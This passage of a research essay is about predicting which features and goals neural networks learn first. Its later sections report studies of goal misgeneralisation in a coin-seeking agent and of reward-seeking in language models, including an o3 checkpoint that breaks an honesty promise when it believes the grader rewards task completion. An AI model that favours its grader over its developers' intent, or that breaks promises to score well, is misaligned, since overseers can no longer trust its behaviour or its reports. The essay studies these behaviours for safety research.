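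Tasks that a model never learns also add to the apparent agreement, because Liu and colleagues placed them together at the end of the ranking. If two models failed on the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their expected rank correlation would still be about 0.34. With 30 shared failures, it would be 0.69. The high correlations therefore partly show that the models fail on the same tasks, which is a weaker claim than that they share a learning order. A correlation calculated only on tasks that both models learned would measure agreement in learning order without the effect of shared failures.

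The checkpoints are also far apart. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model, within the first trillion tokens of training, and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. Two tasks that a model learns between the same two checkpoints count as tied, and small errors in measured accuracy can reverse the order of tasks that emerge close together. Some tasks had only 5 to 20 test questions, so a single answer could change the accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points.

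Widely spaced checkpoints also miss the period in which theory is most precise. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the 512 steps that Im and colleagues examined used only about 1 billion tokens. A first checkpoint at 20 billion tokens would come long after those steps.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. For each task, they recorded a model's internal activity as it answered correctly. They estimated the accuracy curve of one composite from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Averaged over 26 composites, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for the estimate, the average error grew in every model. The results show that tasks with similar internal activity have similar learning curves. The method needs the other tasks' curves from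 the same training run, so it isn't a forecast.

### Phases, seeds and data order

A shared order also appears in how language models predict individual words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers, Mamba and RWKV, and were trained on two datasets. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words just before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words.

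All the models went through similar phases, in which their predictions first came close to the frequencies of short word sequences and later to those of longer ones. This extends the finding about single tokens and pairs in Pythia to other architectures, so the order is unlikely to come from attention alone.

However, the frequency of the sequences alone would produce the same order. A model sees a two-word sequence at least as often as any three-word sequence that contains it, so any learner that needs a certain number of examples per pattern would learn short sequences first, whatever its internal features. The phases are consistent with the theories of learning order, but they aren't evidence for one over another.

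Random differences between training runs limit what any theory could predict. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, which rules out chance as the main cause of the broad pattern. This stability doesn't show that skills learned at nearly the same time are always learned in the same order. Testing that would require knowing when each skill emerged in each run.

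Changing the order of the data is a stronger test, because it changes what a model sees early in training. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in four different orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the text by word frequency, the age at which people usually learn the words, or the variety of verbs. They trained models of up to 410 million parameters in all four orders and a 1-billion-parameter model in two.

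To find phases, they took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. With five states, the models went through the same sequence of phases under all four data orders but spent different amounts of time in each. Sorting by frequency lengthened the second phase, and the other two sorted orders lengthened the third.

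This suggests that the broad course of training does not simply follow the order of the data. But the phases describe the model's weights, so a model could pass through the same five phases while learning skills in a different order. Elgaar and Amiri also fitted the phases only to runs of the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters.

The order of the data did affect some skills. Sorting by verb variety raised final accuracy on one kind of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the model with 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri can't attribute these effects to the words alone, because sorting also changed the mixture of sources. Sorting by frequency, for example, moved more computer code to the start of training. They report final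 accuracies for these skills rather than when the skills emerged, so the effect on learning order is still unknown.

### From a shared order to a predicted one

If learning order depends mainly on the structure of the data, models trained on similar text should learn in similar orders. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this expectation, but nobody had used a theory to derive their ranking of tasks from data statistics before they measured it. At least three simpler explanations could also account for the results: all the models learned from large collections of similar text, some tasks use words and formats that are more common in that text, and some tasks are harder for almost any learner because they need more steps or allow more wrong answers.

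The choice of optimizer could add to the agreement. Changing the optimizer can reverse the learning order in linear networks, and the study did not compare models by optimizer.

The closest result to an advance prediction concerns single facts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures how strongly the counts of single words, pairs and triples in a corpus favour the correct answer to a question. It combines these three measures to predict when Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters acquire each fact. The weights on the measures shift during training from single words towards pairs and triples. On new facts, without refitting, the method explained about 78% of the variation during training in how strongly the models favoured the correct answer.

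Its predictions of the acquisition times themselves were weaker. On a logarithmic time scale, its average errors ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, while guessing the same time for every fact gave errors of 1.04, 2.20 and 0.98 for the three models. Using corpus statistics therefore cut the error by more than half for one model, but by about a quarter at most for the other two. The method also fits its weights to observed data instead of deriving them from the equations of training, so the results show that corpus counts help predict learning times, but not that modes or kernels explain those times.

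In a direct test, researchers would choose parts of the target that they can measure separately, calculate the strength of each from the corpus, and publish the predicted order before training a model. Associations between words are a practical place to start because their statistics are easy to calculate. Skills such as translation would be much harder because nobody knows how to express them as modes of a corpus.

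The most useful cases are those where the theories disagree. One example is a common word that barely affects which word comes next and a rare word that affects it strongly. In a simple network that predicts each word from the one before it, a word's input variance is roughly its frequency, and its target weight is how strongly it changes the prediction. If the common word is four times as frequent and the rare word has six times the effect, the two have the same relation as features A and B in the earlier example. A fixed kernel and full-batch Muon would then learn the common word's association first, while gradient flow from small weights would learn the rare word's first. There is no exact prediction for Adam, so the experiment would also show which of the simpler theories describes it best.

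The prediction would have to beat a ranking by frequency, which already explains much of what the records show. Researchers would need frequent checkpoints, especially in the first billion tokens, and runs with several random seeds to show which differences in learning time are reliable. They would also have to report results for both fixed and relative thresholds.

Finally, researchers could change the corpus and retrain. Adding sentences in which the rare word is followed by its usual successors would make the word more frequent but leave its effect on the prediction roughly the same. Changing the successors while keeping the number of occurrences fixed would change only the effect. In a fixed kernel, only the change in frequency would alter the time needed to learn a given fraction of the association, whereas in a linear network with small initial weights, both changes would.

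## What a prediction about learned goals would require

Word counts give at least a rough idea of when a language model will learn a fact. Nobody has a comparable statistic for goals.

The standard example of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to make actions that earn reward more likely. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each training level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

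To predict such an outcome before training, a theory would have to define the candidate goals as measurable functions, calculate their strengths as the policy changes, and start from a pretrained network. It would also have to predict what happens to the goal learned first and distinguish between goals that agree on all the training data.

### Goals as measurable functions

Defining when a network learns something requires a quantity that can pass a threshold. For a goal, this quantity has to be measured in situations where different goals lead to different actions.

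Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such a quantity in a simple setting. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. They used these choices to give every object a score, where the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time, although nothing in the training required the agents' preferences to be this consistent.

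Language models do not choose from a short list of objects, so researchers have to construct the conflict. Højmark and colleagues did this for reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents which stated that graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses a style at rate R₁ and the second at rate R₂, the measure of reward-seeking is

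logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)).

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version, with documents about only one authority, failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted it. The version with two opposed authorities correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please on short programming tasks.

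The measure covers one candidate goal on one kind of task, and someone must think of the goal first. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the usual vocabulary for describing models is part of the difficulty, and proposes describing them by their "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. The reason is that a description that matches the training dynamics may be more useful. A theory of learning order needs units of this kind and a way to measure each one at every checkpoint.

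### Strengths that change with the policy

Theorists can calculate the strength of each mode once in supervised learning because the training examples stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the examples, so an agent that always runs right collects little data about coins on the left.

The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the change over a single step. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each action a by a factor w(a), and s(a) records whether the action shows some trait. The average of w is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The average of s therefore changes by

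E[ws] − E[w]E[s] = Cov(w, s).

A trait becomes more common if the actions that show it become more probable, even if the trait itself earns no reward. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts and has a habit that appears in 40% of successes and 20% of failures. A training step that makes every success 10% more likely and every failure 10% less likely raises the habit's frequency from 30% to 31%. A habit that never appears has zero covariance with success, so it cannot become more common this way.

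*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates these dynamics with a policy that is a table of action probabilities. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. They verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

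The equation is exact, but it requires the current w and s, so it describes each step only as it happens. Forecasting thousands of steps also requires predicting how the covariance will change. In a neural network, all actions share the same weights, so reinforcing one action changes the probabilities of others. The reward alone therefore does not determine w.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) predict how the learning signal shifts during training for one kind of task. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. Their model is a simplified one-layer transformer that can already perform each step of a problem but must learn to put the steps in the right order. They prove that training only on long problems leaves the gradient close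 to zero at the start. With a mixture of lengths, the model learns short problems first, and this progress makes slightly longer ones learnable.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it solves an L-step problem with probability p^L. The strength of the learning signal is the slope of this success rate with respect to the log-odds of p, which is L p^L (1 − p).

| Length of problem | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
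|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 8 steps | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 32 steps | 0.000000004 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The strongest signal comes first from two-step problems, then from eight-step ones, and finally from 32-step ones. If the data went straight from two-step to 1,000-step problems, the combined signal at p = 0.99 would be only 0.02, and progress would be slow. Huang and colleagues predict long plateaus and sudden jumps when the gaps in difficulty are large. In their multiplication experiments, large gaps between number lengths produced this pattern, while a smooth range of lengths gave steady progress.

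This is a prediction of learning order under reinforcement learning, but the parts are problems of known length that all reward the same skill. Competing goals have no natural scale of difficulty, and progress on one may reduce the learning signal for another.

### A pretrained starting point

Most exact theories assume that training starts from small random weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model instead starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text, which can describe many goals, including pleasing a grader. How often the model produces a behaviour before reinforcement learning may then matter as much as the reward the behaviour earns.

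Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and every alternative earns 0. If training changes only the behaviour's log-odds, by gradient ascent on the average reward, they grow at the rate p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's current probability. A behaviour that starts at 1% takes 108 units of time to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 1,013. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a forum post about how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what follows, also discusses "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

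These times also depend on the training algorithm. GRPO, a common method for language models, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If each group is large enough to contain some successes, the two times become about 20 and 63. The rarer behaviour then takes about three times as long to learn as the more common one, instead of nine times, much as Adam reduces the disadvantage of rare words.

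If training after pretraining were lazy, the theory would be much simpler. Researchers could compute the pretrained network's tangent kernel and rank the parts of the new target by eigenvalue, without explaining how pretraining produced the features. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy. Two more pieces of indirect evidence come from work on reinforcement learning.

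One requirement is that the weights move in a simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined eight models and seven algorithms in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. The largest singular direction of the weight update alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and this part of the update grew linearly during training. By extrapolating from early training, they kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance while training up to 2.5 times faster.

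The other piece of evidence comes from *the path not taken*, an undated online research note, which reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards barely rotates the main directions of the weight matrices. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, acts more on those directions. The two kinds of fine-tuning may therefore need different theories.

Neither finding shows that training is lazy. A change along a single direction can alter a network's features substantially if it is large enough, and weights can move in a straight line while the outputs respond nonlinearly. A more direct test would use the pretrained network's gradients to predict how the actual weight update changes the outputs, then compare that prediction with the real change. The test should use prompts on which the candidate goals conflict, because a linear approximation could work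 well for reasoning accuracy and badly for goals. The extrapolation by Cai and colleagues also needs the beginning of the run it predicts, so it cannot rank goals before training starts.

### What happens to the first goal

Knowing which goal a network learns first is useful only if one also knows what further training does to that goal. The network may keep it, overwrite it or learn another goal alongside it.

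Brown and Young studied this by training agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes absent from the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature's value grew further, and the new feature gained less than it would have alone.

They explain both effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 4, all features start at zero, and the agent learns them equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, red already has a value of 2, so red and diamond gain only 1 each. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. Offered a green cross and a green diamond,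 the agent would choose the cross about 2.7 times as often as the diamond, although its most recent training was on a red diamond. If the training order were reversed, it would prefer the diamond.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, including different learning speeds for different features. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Order affected preferences in these experiments but explained only a small part of their variation. Each training sequence also had only one random seed. The researchers imposed the order of the stages, so the results don't establish that a goal learned early within a single task persists in the same way.

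The amount of data can matter more than the order. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, the cost of relying on a feature is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model that uses the feature, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. As an example, suppose a shortcut has L = 2,000 and D = 0.3, and a more reliable but complex feature has L = 6,000 and D = 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 20,000 examples, and the complex feature is cheaper beyond that.

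The prediction was tested on images of coloured digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. With more examples, the networks switched from using colour to using shape. Across all the variations tested, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

Every image also carried a small watermark that could help predict the label in the training data, but learning it was hard because the network had to memorize many patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, but with more data they relied on the watermark, so more data was not always better. A proxy can therefore be a complex feature, in which case simplicity bias protects against relying on it.

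Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size, so these results show the effect of more data, not longer training. They do not show whether one network would replace its colour feature during a run. They do connect learning speed to the final features, because the estimate of L measures the excess loss a network accumulates before it learns the feature. But the estimate comes from training on each feature separately, so it misses interactions between features, as the single-polynomial experiments do.

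In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Four examples in the input showed which task applied. In one schedule, 90% of the early training sequences came from one task, and the mixture gradually became equal. These networks learned the tasks one after the other, and all 100 runs generalized to new sequences. When the mixture was equal throughout, only 22 of 100 runs generalized, and these learned both tasks at once.

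Bruijns and colleagues then trained the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. Early in this training, networks from the even schedule also refused the other task, while those from the uneven schedule rarely did. When the researchers disabled the attention block in the second layer of the uneven networks, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. Disabling the same block in the even networks lowered accuracy to 52% on the first symbol and 43% on the last.

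Learning the tasks in sequence had added a second mechanism, so one could be suppressed without the other. Learning order may not be essential for this, because the even schedule also produced separate mechanisms in rare settings. Across settings, greater separation was associated with fewer unwanted refusals. Bruijns and colleagues extended the finding to an artificial language, where training that favoured rule-following sentences early led to more robust rule-following later. These are small networks with simple rules, but the results show that a prediction has to include where a goal is represented as well as when it appears.

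### Goals that agree on all the training data

If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, "go right" and "reach the coin" earn the same reward, so measuring performance on these levels gives the same learning time for both goals. The network may still learn to respond to direction before it learns to respond to coins, but researchers can detect this only by testing it on other levels or examining its internal activity.

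Moving the coin remedies the coin problem. Reward-seeking is harder to remedy because the grader determines the reward in every training environment. Wherever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that follows the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough to remove reward-seeking.

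They applied their measure to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if they say it rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
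|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint followed the grader much more closely than the early one. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the model also sided with the grader on coding style more often later in training, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little. Counting remarks about graders might have missed the change, because on another set of tests both checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts.

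This is the closest thing to a learning curve for an unintended goal in a large language model. It shows that reward-seeking grew, but not why, and some was already present at the early checkpoint. The documents themselves also changed behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps by making honesty more salient.

The increase also does not seem to be universal. The forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A theory should be able to explain both results from differences between the models and their training.

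One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, even if it starts rarer. A simple argument about learning order gives the same result. With m equally common environments, a habit that works in only one of them receives 1/m of the training signal, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards receives all of it. If growth is also proportional to starting probability, a general strategy that starts 100 times rarer than the specific habits overtakes them when there are more than 100 environments. The argument assumes that the strategies grow independently and that reward-seeking works equally well in every environment, and both assumptions need testing.

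### The coin at the right-hand end

To predict the order for the coin agent, one first has to measure the two responses separately. Let z be the log-odds of moving right instead of left. If z is 3 with a coin on the right and 1 with a coin on the left, the average, 2, is the agent's "go right" response. Half the difference, 1, is its coin response. The prediction then depends on the following measurements:

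- **Exceptions.** How often is the coin somewhere else, counting only situations the agent actually meets?
- **Reward.** How often does the untrained agent reach the coin at all, and how much more often when it moves right or towards the coin?
- **Starting responses.** How large are the two responses before training?
- **Growth.** How much does a small training step on one level change each response on other levels? The tangent kernel gives this, and it depends on how visible the coin is.
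- **Optimizer.** Does it preserve differences in gradient size, and how large is the batch noise?

A simplified version shows how precise these measurements would have to be. It replaces reinforcement learning with a squared loss whose target is +1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. If r is the "go right" response and c is the coin response, the network outputs r + c when the coin is on the right and r − c when it is on the left. If the coin is always on the right, training stops once r + c = 1, however the total is divided between r and c.

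The strength of a response is the rate at which it grows for a given error. With fixed features and a start from zero, r and c grow in proportion to their strengths. In a two-layer linear network with a separate balanced path for each response, they grow exponentially while small. The table shows the final division between r and c. Its last column shows how much larger the coin response c must be than r at the start for the two-layer network to end with an equal division.

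| Strength of "go right" ÷ strength of "reach the coin" | Fixed features: r and c | Two layers, both starting at 0.001: r and c | Head start that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 22 times |

A 10% advantage therefore produces a mixture of the two goals. With fixed features, the agent leans only slightly to the right when the coin is on the left. The two-layer network prefers the right more strongly, but a coin response that starts less than twice as large is enough to cancel that preference. Full-batch Muon would remove the advantage, because it would grow both responses equally from the same start. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks near a predicted switching point also used both features and shifted gradually from one to the other.

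The strengths are also hard to measure to within 10%. If an untrained agent reaches the coin in 1% of attempts, 10,000 attempts yield about 100 successes, and the standard error of the success rate is about 10% of its value. The uncertainty is as large as the difference being measured. The feature ODE also reverses the kernel's ranking of nearly tied polynomials, so a 10% difference is too small to predict the order. A twofold difference is a more reasonable minimum.

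When exceptions are rare, the agent is slow to learn which goal to prefer. Suppose the coin is on the left in 2% of levels and the two responses have equal strength. With fixed features, the network fits what the responses have in common 49 times faster than it fits the difference between them. Once it has learned the common part, only about 2% of the initial loss remains, but the agent still has no preference for the coin over the right-hand side. If training stops at this point, there is no clear answer to which goal the agent learned first.

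### A test with a registered prediction

The coin task is a good first test because researchers can control all the quantities in the list. They could create 20 conditions by varying how visible the coin is, how often it is on the left, the starting network and the optimizer. Some networks would start from random weights and others from earlier training on finding coins or on moving right. The conditions should be chosen so that the theory predicts the "go right" response comes first in ten of them and the coin response comes first in the other ten. If those predictions were correct, someone who always guessed "go right" would be right in only half the conditions.

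Before training, the researchers would measure the strengths and starting responses with the untrained policy, then publish a predicted order for every condition and the code that produced it. They should publish separate predictions from the fixed kernel and from the small-weight linear theory, and choose conditions where the two disagree. They would also register two thresholds, one at an absolute response size and one at half of each response's final value. Within each of the 20 conditions, the predicted learning times should differ by at least a factor of two. A few extra conditions with a 10% difference would serve as a control, and the registered prediction for these would be that the order varies across random seeds.

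Each condition needs about 20 seeds and frequent checkpoints, especially early in training. At every checkpoint, the researchers would measure both responses on test levels with the coin on the left and on the right, without training the agents on those levels. The order in which the two responses are learned in most seeds would count as the result for that condition. Random guessing gets 15 or more of 20 conditions right only about 2% of the time. The theory should also do better than Brown and Young's model, fitted beforehand to separate agents.

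A second stage would test whether the first response persists. Once it has passed its threshold, the researchers would place the coin at random and continue training. They would preregister a prediction of whether the "go right" response will disappear, stay the same or remain only in unfamiliar levels. Disabling parts of the network, as Bruijns and colleagues did, would show whether the coin response has replaced the earlier mechanism or developed beside it.

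Researchers could then apply the same plan to an open language model. Before a new reinforcement-learning run, they would estimate how often the model reasons about its grader and how strongly this reasoning correlates with reward. They would use these estimates to predict whether reward-seeking will increase and, if so, by which checkpoint. They would then test the prediction with pairs of contrasting documents. To check the proposed effect of task diversity, they would compare runs that use few kinds of task with runs that use many.

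The pattern of failures would help locate the problem. If predictions succeed when training starts from random weights but fail when it starts from pretrained ones, the theory does not adequately describe the pretrained features. If they succeed early in training but fail later, the likely cause is the changing policy. If they fail from random weights even when the predicted learning times are far apart, that would mean the calculated strengths do not determine which goal the agent learns first.
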